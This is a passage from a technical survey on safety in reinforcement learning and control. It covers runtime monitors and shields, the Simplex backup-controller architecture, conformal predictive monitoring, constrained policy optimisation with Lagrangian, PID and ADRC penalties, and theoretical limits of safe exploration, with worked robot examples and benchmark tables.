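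Ending a run early never breaks a safety property of this kind, so engineers can run several monitors at once and enforce all their rules. Shields don't always combine this way, since two shields together might block every action. But Schneider requires that the program be unable to tamper with the monitor and that the labels be complete. A rule against sending messages after reading a file needs a state machine with only two states, but the label "send" has to cover every way of sending, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

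A monitor that can only stop a program also can't make it finish its work. It can make sure that a seller who has taken a payment does nothing except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver. *More Enforceable Security Policies* extends the analysis to monitors that suppress or insert actions without ending the program. One of these could hold back the payment until the seller delivers and then insert it, so that every finished run contains both or neither. Such monitors can enforce more than safety properties, because a payment without a delivery is a breach that a later delivery repairs. This works only if the seller is willing to deliver before being paid, which is again an assumption about how the environment responds.

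### A trusted backup controller

Switching off an aircraft's flight controller is dangerous, unlike ending a database program, which is usually harmless. Rather than shutting the system down, the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in 2001, switches to a backup. A complex, unverified controller runs the system until a switching condition is met, and then a simple, trusted one takes over. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

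*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program reorder the items in a list, but not add, delete or change them, and then check whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and this guarantee requires no model of anything outside the computer.

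In physical control, there is usually no way to check whether a command is correct. Sha instead checks whether the command leads to a state the backup controller can still handle. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions where the secondary controller is stable.

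The backup has to keep the system safe, but it doesn't have to be good at the task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For the car, a backup that only brakes is enough. But Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, note that engineers must design the switching rule for each system, and that outside a certain region the backup probably cannot recover.

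Suppose the car's monitor checks every half second, during which the car travels 10 metres. It lets the main controller continue only if the car will be at least 40 metres from the cliff at the next check, so the brakes come on between 40 and 50 metres away. If rain cuts the braking rate from 5 to 4 m/s², stopping takes 50 metres, and the car goes over the edge even though every part of the software worked as designed.

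Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, make these assumptions explicit for a self-driving car. Their theorem requires that:

- the check never approves an unsafe action;
- the car starts in a set of states where the backup always has a safe action that keeps it in the set;
- the system stays within the conditions for which both of these hold.

The proof then takes a few lines, because every executed action either passed the check or came from the backup. Nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the assumptions. For instance, the check must also reject actions that would take the car out of the recoverable set, because otherwise the next step has no guarantee. The application also assumes that obstacles don't move, sensors work and brakes engage. Its laser-based detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance x only if the obstacle is at least kx + b high,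 where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm, and this limits the car's safe speed.

An earlier version of this system braked for obstacles anywhere in view. Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use lane positions from the learned system, so it eases off the throttle instead of braking when an obstacle is in the next lane. They reasonably argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, but their bounds show that the risk can be higher than before when lane and obstacle detection fail together.

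An experiment by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, shows most clearly how much a wrong model matters. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its path. They computed in advance the states from which each of two simple path-following controllers can recover, which took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. While the robot drives, the monitor predicts where the main controller's command will take it and switches to a backup if neither path-following controller could recover from there. This check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

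To test it, they injected faults into the main controller, such as reversed steering, and varied how many control periods the prediction covered. The table gives the largest distance from the path, in metres, across all the backup configurations they tried.

| Setting | 1 period | 5 periods | 10 periods | 15 periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation using the same equations as the proof | 0.98 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
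| Gazebo simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, circular path | 3.28 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Physical robot, circular paths | 11.44 | 2.31 | 1.11 | 0.68 |

With matching equations, looking one period ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs. On the physical robot, the same look-ahead allowed an error of more than 11 metres. Looking 15 periods ahead, or 0.75 seconds, kept the robot within its limit in every configuration, because the monitor switched early enough to compensate for the model's errors. There were no violations in the 70 interventions at that setting, but if the interventions were independent, a true failure rate of up to about 4% would also be consistent with that result at 95% confidence. Jäger and colleagues found the 15-period setting by trial, and no theorem supports it. They propose adding wheel slip and actuator delay to the advance calculation, so that a proof could replace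 the tuning.

Another option is to verify the main policy instead of the backup. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides a trained network's inputs into regions that are provably safe and regions that might be unsafe, and activates a shield only in the second kind. This greatly reduces the computation needed for shielding, but the potentially unsafe regions still need a shield.

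### Forecasts with statistical error bounds

Predictive monitors try to predict breaches without a hand-written model of the dynamics, by forecasting what the system will do next and checking the forecast against the rule. In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) learn the forecasting model from recorded trajectories. Because this model can be wrong, they use conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures a forecaster's past errors and adds a margin to cover them.

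Suppose a monitor forecasts how close the warehouse robot will come to the stairwell in the next three seconds. Engineers record 99 runs that they did not use for training and note how far each forecast overstated the true clearance. They take the 95th smallest of these errors, say 0.4 metres. The monitor then subtracts 0.4 metres from each new forecast and calls the backup policy if the result is negative.

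The reasoning uses no physics. If the new run comes from the same source as the 99 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The chance that it is among the five largest is 5%, so the true clearance is at least the corrected forecast with probability at least 95%. In general, for n recorded errors and an allowed failure rate δ, the margin is the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. An inaccurate forecaster leads to a wide margin, which keeps the bound valid but makes the robot stop more often than it needs to.

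This bound applies only to the forecast. If the backup needs four seconds to stop the robot, a correct warning three seconds ahead comes too late.

The bound is also an average over runs. Suppose a car goes straight at a junction 90% of the time and turns the other 10%. A monitor whose bounds hold for 98% of the straight runs and only 68% of the turns still reaches 95% overall. To address this, Cairoli and colleagues calibrate each kind of manoeuvre separately, which requires enough recorded examples of the rare ones. In their simulated tests, the calibration sets had 600 starting states with 300 trajectories each.

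Conformal prediction can also put error bounds on the labelling. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate from camera images how far a scene is from breaking each of a set of basic rules. Combining two rules with "and" takes the lower of their values, and "or" takes the higher. Neither operation can make an error larger, so a single calibration covers every combination of the basic rules. Engineers can choose a bound that holds throughout an episode or a weaker one that holds at a randomly chosen moment. In tests on real driving data from Waymo, the bounds held as often as guaranteed. The calibration needs images paired with the true distances, which someone has to measure first.

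All of these bounds depend on new runs resembling the recorded ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as reasons they might not. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) widens the margin to allow for a limited shift, but someone has to specify how large the shift could be. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) adjusts the margin during operation, widening it more after severe violations. The method aims to limit the frequency and severity of violations but doesn't guarantee that there will be none.

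A monitor can also test whether an existing safety proof still fits the system. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this without a calibration set. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that establishes safety as long as its average change per step obeys a stated condition. The monitor keeps a running score that grows as evidence against that condition builds up. In the standard form of such tests, the score starts at 1 and, if the condition still holds, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Operators can therefore check the score after every step and raise an alarm at 20, and the overall false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%. This guarantee doesn't limit how long a justified alarm takes, so a car with failing brakes could pass the last point where it could stop before the score reached 20.

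## What do learned constraint methods promise, and how close do they come?

Learned constraint methods train an agent to keep its average cost under a limit, rather than checking its behaviour from outside as shields and monitors do. Most guarantee this only once training has converged.

In symbols, the CMDP they try to solve is:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit.

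### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most common approach turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning in which each unit of cost takes λ off the reward. But the right λ is hard to guess. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 point for each fast step and nothing for a slow one. A fast step has a 0.005 probability of a fall, so it is worth 1 − 0.005λ points. The robot does best by always going fast if λ is below 200 and by always going slowly if λ is above 200. At exactly 200, every plan scores the same, so no fixed λ makes the plan with ten fast steps score higher than all the others.

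*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar jump with a simulated four-legged robot, which earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot committed a huge number of safety violations. With a weight of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward.

Lagrangian methods therefore adjust λ during training. The policy should make L as large as possible, while λ should make it as small as possible, so that breaking the limit never pays. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C(π) − d), and a small step downhill gives the update

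λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)),

where α is a learning rate. The penalty rises while cost is above the limit and drops while it is below. In each round, the agent collects some episodes, estimates its average cost, updates λ and then improves its policy on the penalised reward.

Suppose the warehouse robot starts with λ = 0 and α = 100. It goes fast all the way and falls on 9.5% of trips, which is 4.5 percentage points over the limit, so each update adds about 4.5 to λ. It takes about 45 updates for λ to pass 200, and every policy before then breaks the limit. A larger α would shorten this phase. But Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the proofs that Lagrangian methods converge have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy. When λ changes slowly, training can produce many unsafe policies before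 the penalty takes full effect.

### Why the penalty overshoots

Apart from the floor at zero, λ is α times the sum of all past excess cost. Control engineers call this integral control, and it is known to overshoot and oscillate. Suppose the robot changes its behaviour gradually, so that its fall rate drifts down from 9.5% after λ passes 200. λ keeps rising until the fall rate reaches the 5% limit, and by then the penalty is much too high, so the robot goes on slowing down well past the point where it needs to. λ then starts to drop, but the robot speeds up again only once λ is below 200, and the cycle repeats. The penalty lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees), as Stooke and colleagues found in their own training runs.

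They explain it with an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988. In a simplified version of the problem, where learning is continuous and the cost has to equal the limit, the dynamics are

ẍ + Aẋ + α g(x) ∇g(x) = 0,

where x stands for the policy's parameters and g(x) is the cost minus the limit. This is the equation of an oscillator, like a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the cost back towards the limit, and Aẋ acts as friction. The amount of friction depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost, which the designer doesn't choose. If there is little of it, the cost swings back and forth across the limit.

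The remedy comes from a standard industrial controller, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Stooke and colleagues set the penalty to

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Δ is the current excess cost, I is the running sum of past excesses, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if cost fell. The three K values are settings, and with K_P and K_D at zero, this is the classical update. The proportional term shrinks as soon as the cost starts to fall, and it adds friction in the oscillator equation. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still under the limit.

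In tests on simulated robots, adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation while rewards stayed high. Raising the integral gain, K_I, far enough also stopped the oscillation, but it made the penalty jump between extremes and lowered the robots' rewards. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in one of the harder tasks.

The settings still depend on the scale of the rewards. If a fast step earned the warehouse robot 10 points instead of 1, the balance point would move from 200 to 2,000, and the same settings would take ten times as long to reach it. Stooke and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's.

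Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID settings remain fragile and rarely carry over between tasks. Their alternative, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), treats everything that makes the cost fluctuate during training as one unknown disturbance. It continually estimates this disturbance from recent costs and adjusts the penalty update to compensate. ADRC also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and gradually falls to d. For a robot that falls on 9.5% of trips, the target would drop to 9% at first, then 8%, and reach 5% only later. This avoids sudden jumps in the penalty, but the method therefore accepts early violations by design.

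Zhang and colleagues prove that ADRC has less lag than integral control if its estimator is fast enough, and they bound the average violation over time. Both proofs assume a simplified system in which cost responds to λ roughly as a moving object responds to a force. The results suggest why the method should help, but they don't guarantee a limit on how often a real agent breaks the rules.

### Constrained Policy Optimization and its bound

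Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) has a more ambitious goal than the Lagrangian methods, which is to keep every policy during training close to the limit. At each update, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those with an estimated cost of at most d and an average KL divergence from the old policy of at most δ. KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities have changed. CPO doesn't carry a penalty over from one update to the next.

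The second condition is there because the estimates come from states that the old policy visited. A new policy visits somewhat different states, and the estimates get worse the more it differs. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

ε is the largest amount, across all states, by which the expected future cost would rise or fall if the agent chose its next action with the new policy and then went back to the old one.

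With typical values of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the term added to the limit is about 1,400 times ε, mostly because dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies it by 10,000. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound gives no information once ε is above about 0.07.

The warehouse robot shows how loose the bound can be even when ε is tiny. Suppose its policy takes a fast step with probability 0.50 at every position, and an update within the allowed KL divergence raises this to 0.56. Then ε is 0.06 × 0.005 = 0.0003, and the added term is 0.42. The discounted probability of a fall rises from about 4.5% to just under 5%, but the theorem only guarantees that it is at most 47%.

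Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that would guarantee that the policy stays within the cost limit after every update, given a safe starting policy. They don't use it because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1. CPO is a looser version, and the code approximates it further by treating reward and cost as linear functions of the policy's parameters. If these approximations leave the policy over the limit and no allowed step would bring it back under, the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost. In most of their experiments, they add a safety margin to the cost, using a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. This estimate is much like the safety critics in learned shields.

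The case for CPO rests more on experiments than on the theorem. In the original tests, it kept cost close to the limit in all the environments. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of policy update usually ended up under the limit but exceeded it during training. With the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method kept cost roughly acceptable until around update 350, when the robot learned to run. Running suddenly required a much larger penalty, and the penalty weight λ did not increase fast enough. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could also reduce reward substantially.

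### What the average hides

Even a method that met the limit perfectly would control only an average. The warehouse robot that goes fast all the way on a random half of its trips would still meet the limit, because it would fall on 4.8% of trips overall, even though each fast trip carries a 9.5% risk of a fall.

Training can produce the same pattern over time. A robot whose penalty oscillates might go fast on every trip one week and slowly the next. The average risk over the two weeks would look acceptable, but someone who worked below the stairwell in the first week would have faced nearly twice the permitted risk.

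The standard benchmarks allow more than a small average risk. In OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019), simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards, in episodes of 1,000 steps. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended it with more robots and tasks, and researchers now usually set the cost limit at 25 per episode. If each unsafe step costs 1, the robot can be in an unsafe state 2.5% of the time. Touching a hazard doesn't end the episode, so the limit works as an allowance for minor contacts and would make no sense for serious accidents such as falling down a stairwell.

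The cost limit of 25 is a convention that makes results comparable, and it is stricter in some tasks than in others. Ji and colleagues trained agents without any constraint, and these reached a cost of about 48 when a simple point robot had to find goals and about 400 when a car had to press buttons. Meeting the limit means cutting the cost by about half in the first task and by about 94% in the second.

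### Results with a limit of 25

Zhang and colleagues compared the three ways of updating λ on these tasks. The table gives the percentage of training episodes with a cost above 25, averaged over five runs, with PPO as the learning algorithm.

| Task | Classical | PID | ADRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car pressing buttons | 89.8 | 85.1 | 50.2 |
| Car driving in a circle | 46.7 | 52.8 | 21.4 |
| Racecar reaching goals | 80.9 | 72.3 | 47.1 |
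| Racecar pushing a box | 57.9 | 70.8 | 47.3 |

A CMDP limits average cost, while the table counts single episodes, so a policy that averaged exactly 25 could easily exceed 25 in half of its episodes without breaking the constraint. In the button task, though, average cost over all of training was 84, 69 and 34 for the three updates, so all three broke the constraint.

ADRC did best in every row, while PID did worse than the classical update in two of the four. Results also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 25 percentage points. The task and learning algorithm mattered at least as much as the update rule. When the button-pressing car was trained with TD3 or a related algorithm, DDPG, about 99% of episodes exceeded the limit, whichever of the three updates was used. When a four-legged robot trained with PPO had to reach goals or push a box, less than 0.5% of episodes exceeded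 the limit with any of the updates.

Fewer violations can also mean less reward. When a one-legged hopper trained with the learning algorithm TRPO had to obey a speed limit, switching from PID to ADRC cut the violation rate from 39% to 0.9%, but average reward also fell from about 1,450 to 1,080.

The theory concerns policies at the end of training, and these come closer to the limit. Ji and colleagues report final costs for many methods on 20 navigation tasks. PPO with the classical update ended over the limit on 6 of them, PPO with PID on 11 and CPO on 12. They also found that PID made very unsafe episodes rarer than the classical update did, so the count of tasks may make PID look worse than it is. On six tasks with speed limits, the three methods were almost always under the limit. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater randomness of the navigation tasks.

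More recent methods do better. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a correction that applies only while cost is over the limit. The correction is strong when cost barely responds to small changes in the policy and weaker when cost responds sharply, so that it doesn't overshoot. CSPO's final average cost was below the limit of 25 on all nine tasks, whereas CPO ended at 33.3 on the button task. On the four navigation tasks, CSPO's final cost was between 23.4 and 24.4, nearly the whole allowance, as expected of a method that maximises reward within a budget.

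### Setting the limit to zero

If any violation would be a catastrophe, the obvious choice is to set the limit on average cost to zero. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero means no violations. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit confuses what the designer wants with a setting for the algorithm, and they tested how existing methods perform with a limit of zero.

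When the cost limit is zero, the multiplier λ in Lagrangian methods can rise but never fall, because cost can't drop below the limit. If λ starts small, the agent may behave unsafely for a long time, and if it grows too large, the agent stays overcautious permanently.

CPO has a different problem. It spends much of its time in the recovery mode that ignores reward. Suppose the only way to the warehouse goods is the corridor beside the stairwell, and the robot hasn't yet learned to go slowly there. The fastest way to reduce falls is to stay out of the corridor. Wagner and colleagues prove for a small example of this kind that CPO never enters the corridor more often than it did at the start, even though a perfectly safe way through exists.

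SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction, set at 75%, of the largest cost reduction available within the permitted step, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. For finite environments and exact updates, the policy provably converges to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

Each method was trained for 20 million steps on seven tasks, using the more hazardous versions of the navigation tasks. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a violation, followed by the average reward when episodes with a violation count as zero. The last two columns show PPO with the classical update and PPO with the PID update.

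| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | Classical | PID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car, circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 86%, 7.5 | 91%, 0.96 |
| Point, push | 79%, 0.33 | 77%, −1.2 | 59%, −0.29 | 79%, −2.7 |
| Car, push | 71%, 0.38 | 93%, −1.3 | 65%, −0.13 | 72%, −0.71 |
| Point, goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 47%, 1.3 | 81%, −1.8 |
| Car, goal | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 45%, 1.2 | 69%, −0.59 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 58%, 510 | 84%, 860 |
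| Swimmer, speed limit | 98%, 48 | 99%, −3.8 | 57%, 18 | 95%, −0.33 |

SB-TRPO was the only one of the four to earn positive reward on every task. CPO was safer on three of the four push and goal tasks, but its rewards there were negative. These tasks give a small reward for moving towards the goal, so a negative score suggests the robot tended to move away from it.

No method came near zero violations on the harder tasks. C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, was the safest on the goal tasks, but it still had violations in 11% to 12% of episodes, with rewards of about −2. SB-TRPO had violations in about a third of its episodes on those tasks. Its average cost was 18, within the usual limit of 25, but since two thirds of the episodes had no cost, the others must have averaged more than 50.

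Raising the limit from 0 to 15 made the older methods much less safe on the easier tasks without substantially increasing their reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but became clearly less safe. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the remaining violations occur partly because all these methods learn from rare cost signals and noisy estimates. A robot that seldom breaks the rules provides few examples of violations to learn from.

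### The case for learned constraints

The strongest argument for these methods is that they work on problems where nobody knows how to build a shield. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid whose state has 102 variables, while Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit of one widely used exact method for computing safe sets at about four. Ji and colleagues include tasks where the agent sees only camera images and tasks where two robotic hands throw and catch a ball. Developers also use constrained training on language models, for which a complete model of the environment is even less feasible.

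The high violation rates during training also matter less because nearly all of this training takes place in simulation. Wagner and colleagues explicitly assume simulated training and judge only the finished policy. If a simulated car hits an obstacle in 90% of its training episodes, the crashes waste only computing time.

A simulator is still a model of the environment that someone had to write, but learned constraint methods need much less from it than shields need from their models. A shield has to account for everything the environment could do, which quickly becomes infeasible, while a learning agent only has to run the simulator many times and observe what happens. Errors in the simulator still carry over to the finished policy. Ji and colleagues warn that results from their benchmark may not transfer well to complex real-world applications. They also expect more training to move into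 the real world, because situations such as people and machines sharing control are hard to simulate. Violations during that training would do real harm.

For some costs, the designer cares about the average. A delivery robot must not run down its battery before the end of its round, and a factory wants to limit wear on a robot's joints. One trip that uses a lot of battery does no harm if the others use little. A CMDP describes such problems well, and a method that ends up slightly under the limit meets the requirement.

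The argument for learned constraints is weakest where the rules are already known. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine benchmark tasks from industrial planning, such as scheduling power stations, blending fuels and managing stocks. In the power task, a generator that has started or stopped must stay that way for a minimum time, like the valve on the water tank. The benchmark's code already contains this rule, repairs any schedule that breaks it and gives the agent a penalty. Learned constraint methods coped with some of the nine tasks but showed fundamental limitations on others. An engineer with the same equations could use them to block bad schedules directly, without having an agent rediscover them from penalties.

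Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment even for tasks where learning is the only practical way to get a policy.

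## Can an agent learn to be safe while knowing nothing in advance?

No algorithm can guarantee that an agent will learn to be safe if the agent knows nothing in advance. Such an agent can find out which actions are dangerous only by trying them, and if a mistake is permanent, it finds out too late to avoid the harm.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no way to tell beforehand which is which. The warehouse robot would face this problem at two identical, unmarked doors, one leading to the goods and the other to the stairwell.

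In a second building, the doors are swapped. Until the robot opens a door, it observes the same things in both buildings, so it must choose the left door with the same probability p in both. It falls with probability p in one building and 1 − p in the other. These add up to 1, so in at least one building it falls with probability at least 1/2. Tossing a coin gives exactly 1/2 in both, and no method has a better worst case.

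Learning theorists measure such failures by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a reference such as the best policy. Learning succeeds if regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, an agent that chooses between them by tossing a coin has an expected regret of about T/2, so its expected average loss stays at about 1/2 per step.

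Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any error. Plaut and colleagues criticise a less obvious form of this assumption, which is measuring the agent against the best policy from its current state. By that standard, an agent performs perfectly even when an earlier error has left it with only equally bad options.

Every real way out adds something that the agent in the puzzle lacks:

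| Added assumption | What the agent can then do | Main cost or weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known constraint or rough model | Rule out dangerous actions before trying them | Someone has to supply it, and it has to be right |
| Safe fallback | Wait, or start from safe behaviour | The fallback may reveal nothing about other actions |
| Smoothness | Infer the risk of a situation from similar ones | Needs a reliable measure of similarity |
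| Mentor | Learn about a danger without an accident | May need a very large number of questions |
| Tolerated harm | Learn from accidents | The accidents happen |

The first and most direct assumption is that the agent starts with a set of possible outcomes for each action, and that this set includes the true one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes this assumption and calls safe exploration "almost impossible" when the model is completely unknown. The conservative abstraction behind a shield must likewise include the system's true behavior.

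### Where caution helps and where it fails

An agent that can safely do nothing avoids the coin toss, but it learns nothing while it waits. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study when such an agent should act. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation x and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works in one familiar situation, the origin, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The distance ‖x‖ from the origin therefore measures how unfamiliar a situation is.

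Their first theorem shows that committing in the first round without looking at x can lead to infinite expected regret. If committing earns 1 − L‖x‖ and abstaining would have earned 0, the regret is at least L‖x‖ − 1. When the expected value of ‖x‖ is infinite, the expected regret is infinite too.

An average distance can be infinite even when every distance is finite. Suppose the chance of a distance above r is 1/r, for every r above 1. Distances between 10 and 100 are ten times rarer than those between 1 and 10, but also ten times larger, so both ranges add the same amount to the average. Each further tenfold range adds that amount again, and there are infinitely many of them, so the average is infinite.

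This is a strong condition. A robot that works in one building does not meet it, because its expected loss from a careless first move is finite, though possibly ruinous.

The second theorem shows that caution fails when every situation is far from familiar ones. Suppose every situation lies at distance T from the familiar ones, and a coin toss decides whether committing always earns 1 or always earns 1 − LT. Abstaining reveals nothing about the coin, so the agent can't know the result before it first commits. If it ever commits, it has a one-in-two chance of losing LT − 1, for an average regret of at least (LT − 1)/2. If it never commits, it has a one-in-two chance of missing a reward of 1 in each of the T rounds, for an average regret of T/2. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, these two values are 499.5 and 500. In both cases, regret grows in proportion to T.

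This proof moves the situations farther away as the number of rounds, T, grows. When the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm achieves sublinear regret. It abstains beyond a distance of about ln T, which is 13.8 for a million rounds, so the loss from a single commitment is at most about L ln T. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful. The algorithm must be given L and the noise level of the rewards, and abstaining must be safe everywhere.

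### A safe place to start

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) requires the learner to satisfy an unknown constraint in every round, with high probability. The learner can do this only if it starts with some actions it knows to be safe, and even then it may never be able to add to them.

Suppose the warehouse robot loads a shelf that sags by f centimetres per kilogram and must not sag by more than 1 centimetre. If the robot knows that f is at most 1, it can safely start with a 1-kilogram load. By measuring the sag, it might find that f is 0.1 and that the shelf can hold 10 kilograms. But if f could be any positive number, the only load the robot knows to be safe is zero. An empty shelf does not sag, whether it is strong or weak, so the robot learns nothing and never loads it.

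Sridharan and Yoo's own example works the same way. An action a is safe if f · a ≤ 0, where f is an unknown vector of length at most 1, and the learner initially knows only that a = 0 is safe. Measuring the constraint at a = 0 gives 0 plus noise for every possible f, so the learner can never leave a = 0, even though linear constraints like this one are easy to learn from unrestricted data.

More generally, a learner cannot safely leave its safe set if every action outside it would be unsafe under some constraint that fits everything the learner could measure inside. If the best action inside is worse than the best truly safe action by c, the learner's regret is at least cT. For problems with finitely many actions, Sridharan and Yoo rule this out by assuming that any two candidate constraints differ noticeably on at least one initially safe action. The difficulty also disappears if violations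 only need to average out to zero in the long run, because the learner can then try actions it isn't sure are safe.

### Zero violations or a bounded total

In a CMDP, the safe starting point is a policy. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs in advance. The agent acts in K episodes, each starting afresh, and its expected cost per episode must not exceed a limit τ.

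In the first case, the agent knows a strictly safe policy, one with an expected cost c₀ below the limit τ. It repeats this policy until it has enough data. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those that stay within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate of cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never violates the limit in any of the K episodes, and its regret grows roughly as √K.

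Because the limit applies to average cost, the agent can try actions its safe policy never takes and learn from them. Suppose the warehouse robot knows that slow steps are safe but knows nothing about fast ones. Even if every fast step made it fall, it could take one on 5% of its trips and still meet the 5% limit. Those trips provide data about fast steps, and the robot can take more of them as its estimate of the risk drops. "Zero violations" therefore means that expected cost never exceeds the limit, though the robot may still fall. If the limit were zero, the robot could not experiment with fast steps this way.

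The margin τ − c₀ also affects how fast the agent learns. The main term of the regret bound is proportional to 1/(τ − c₀), so it would be five times as large for a starting policy with a 4% risk of a fall as for one with no risk. The agent spends its opening episodes on the safe policy, and the upper bound on their number is proportional to H⁴S³A/(τ − c₀)² for small margins, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 20 steps, 21 states, two actions and a margin of 0.05, this is about a trillion trips, before constants and logarithms. The robot would probably need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

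*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces the main term of the regret bound by a factor of √(HS), or about 20 in the warehouse, and still guarantees zero violations. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent explores while its uncertainty about future costs is acceptable, and switches to a cautious prior policy within the episode before it is too late to stay safe.

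In Liu and colleagues' second case, the agent knows that a strictly safe policy exists and how far that policy stays below the limit, but not which policy it is. The agent may therefore break the limit in early episodes. The algorithm uses an adjustable penalty, like the Lagrangian methods, and at first aims for a stricter limit than the real one. With high probability, total violation stays below a constant, however many episodes follow. Earlier algorithms' bounds grew as √K, where K is the number of episodes, so they were ten times as large after a million episodes as after 10,000.

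But in this total, safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. A robot that alternated between all-fast and all-slow trips would keep the total small while breaking the limit on half of its trips. Yu and colleagues warn about this cancellation and count only the excesses, so their guarantee of zero violations covers each episode separately.

### Asking a mentor

A mentor can tell the robot which door leads to the stairwell before it opens either. But a mentor alone is not enough if the agent is to become self-sufficient. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that if the number of questions is sublinear, the probability of catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even when the mentor's choices are perfectly safe.

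The proof spreads a tiny risk over many situations. Suppose each situation is a point between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions, one of which is safe. The line is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss in each decides which action is safe. With L = 1, smoothness limits the risk of the wrong action to 1 in 20,000 at the middle of a section and 1 in 40,000 on average.

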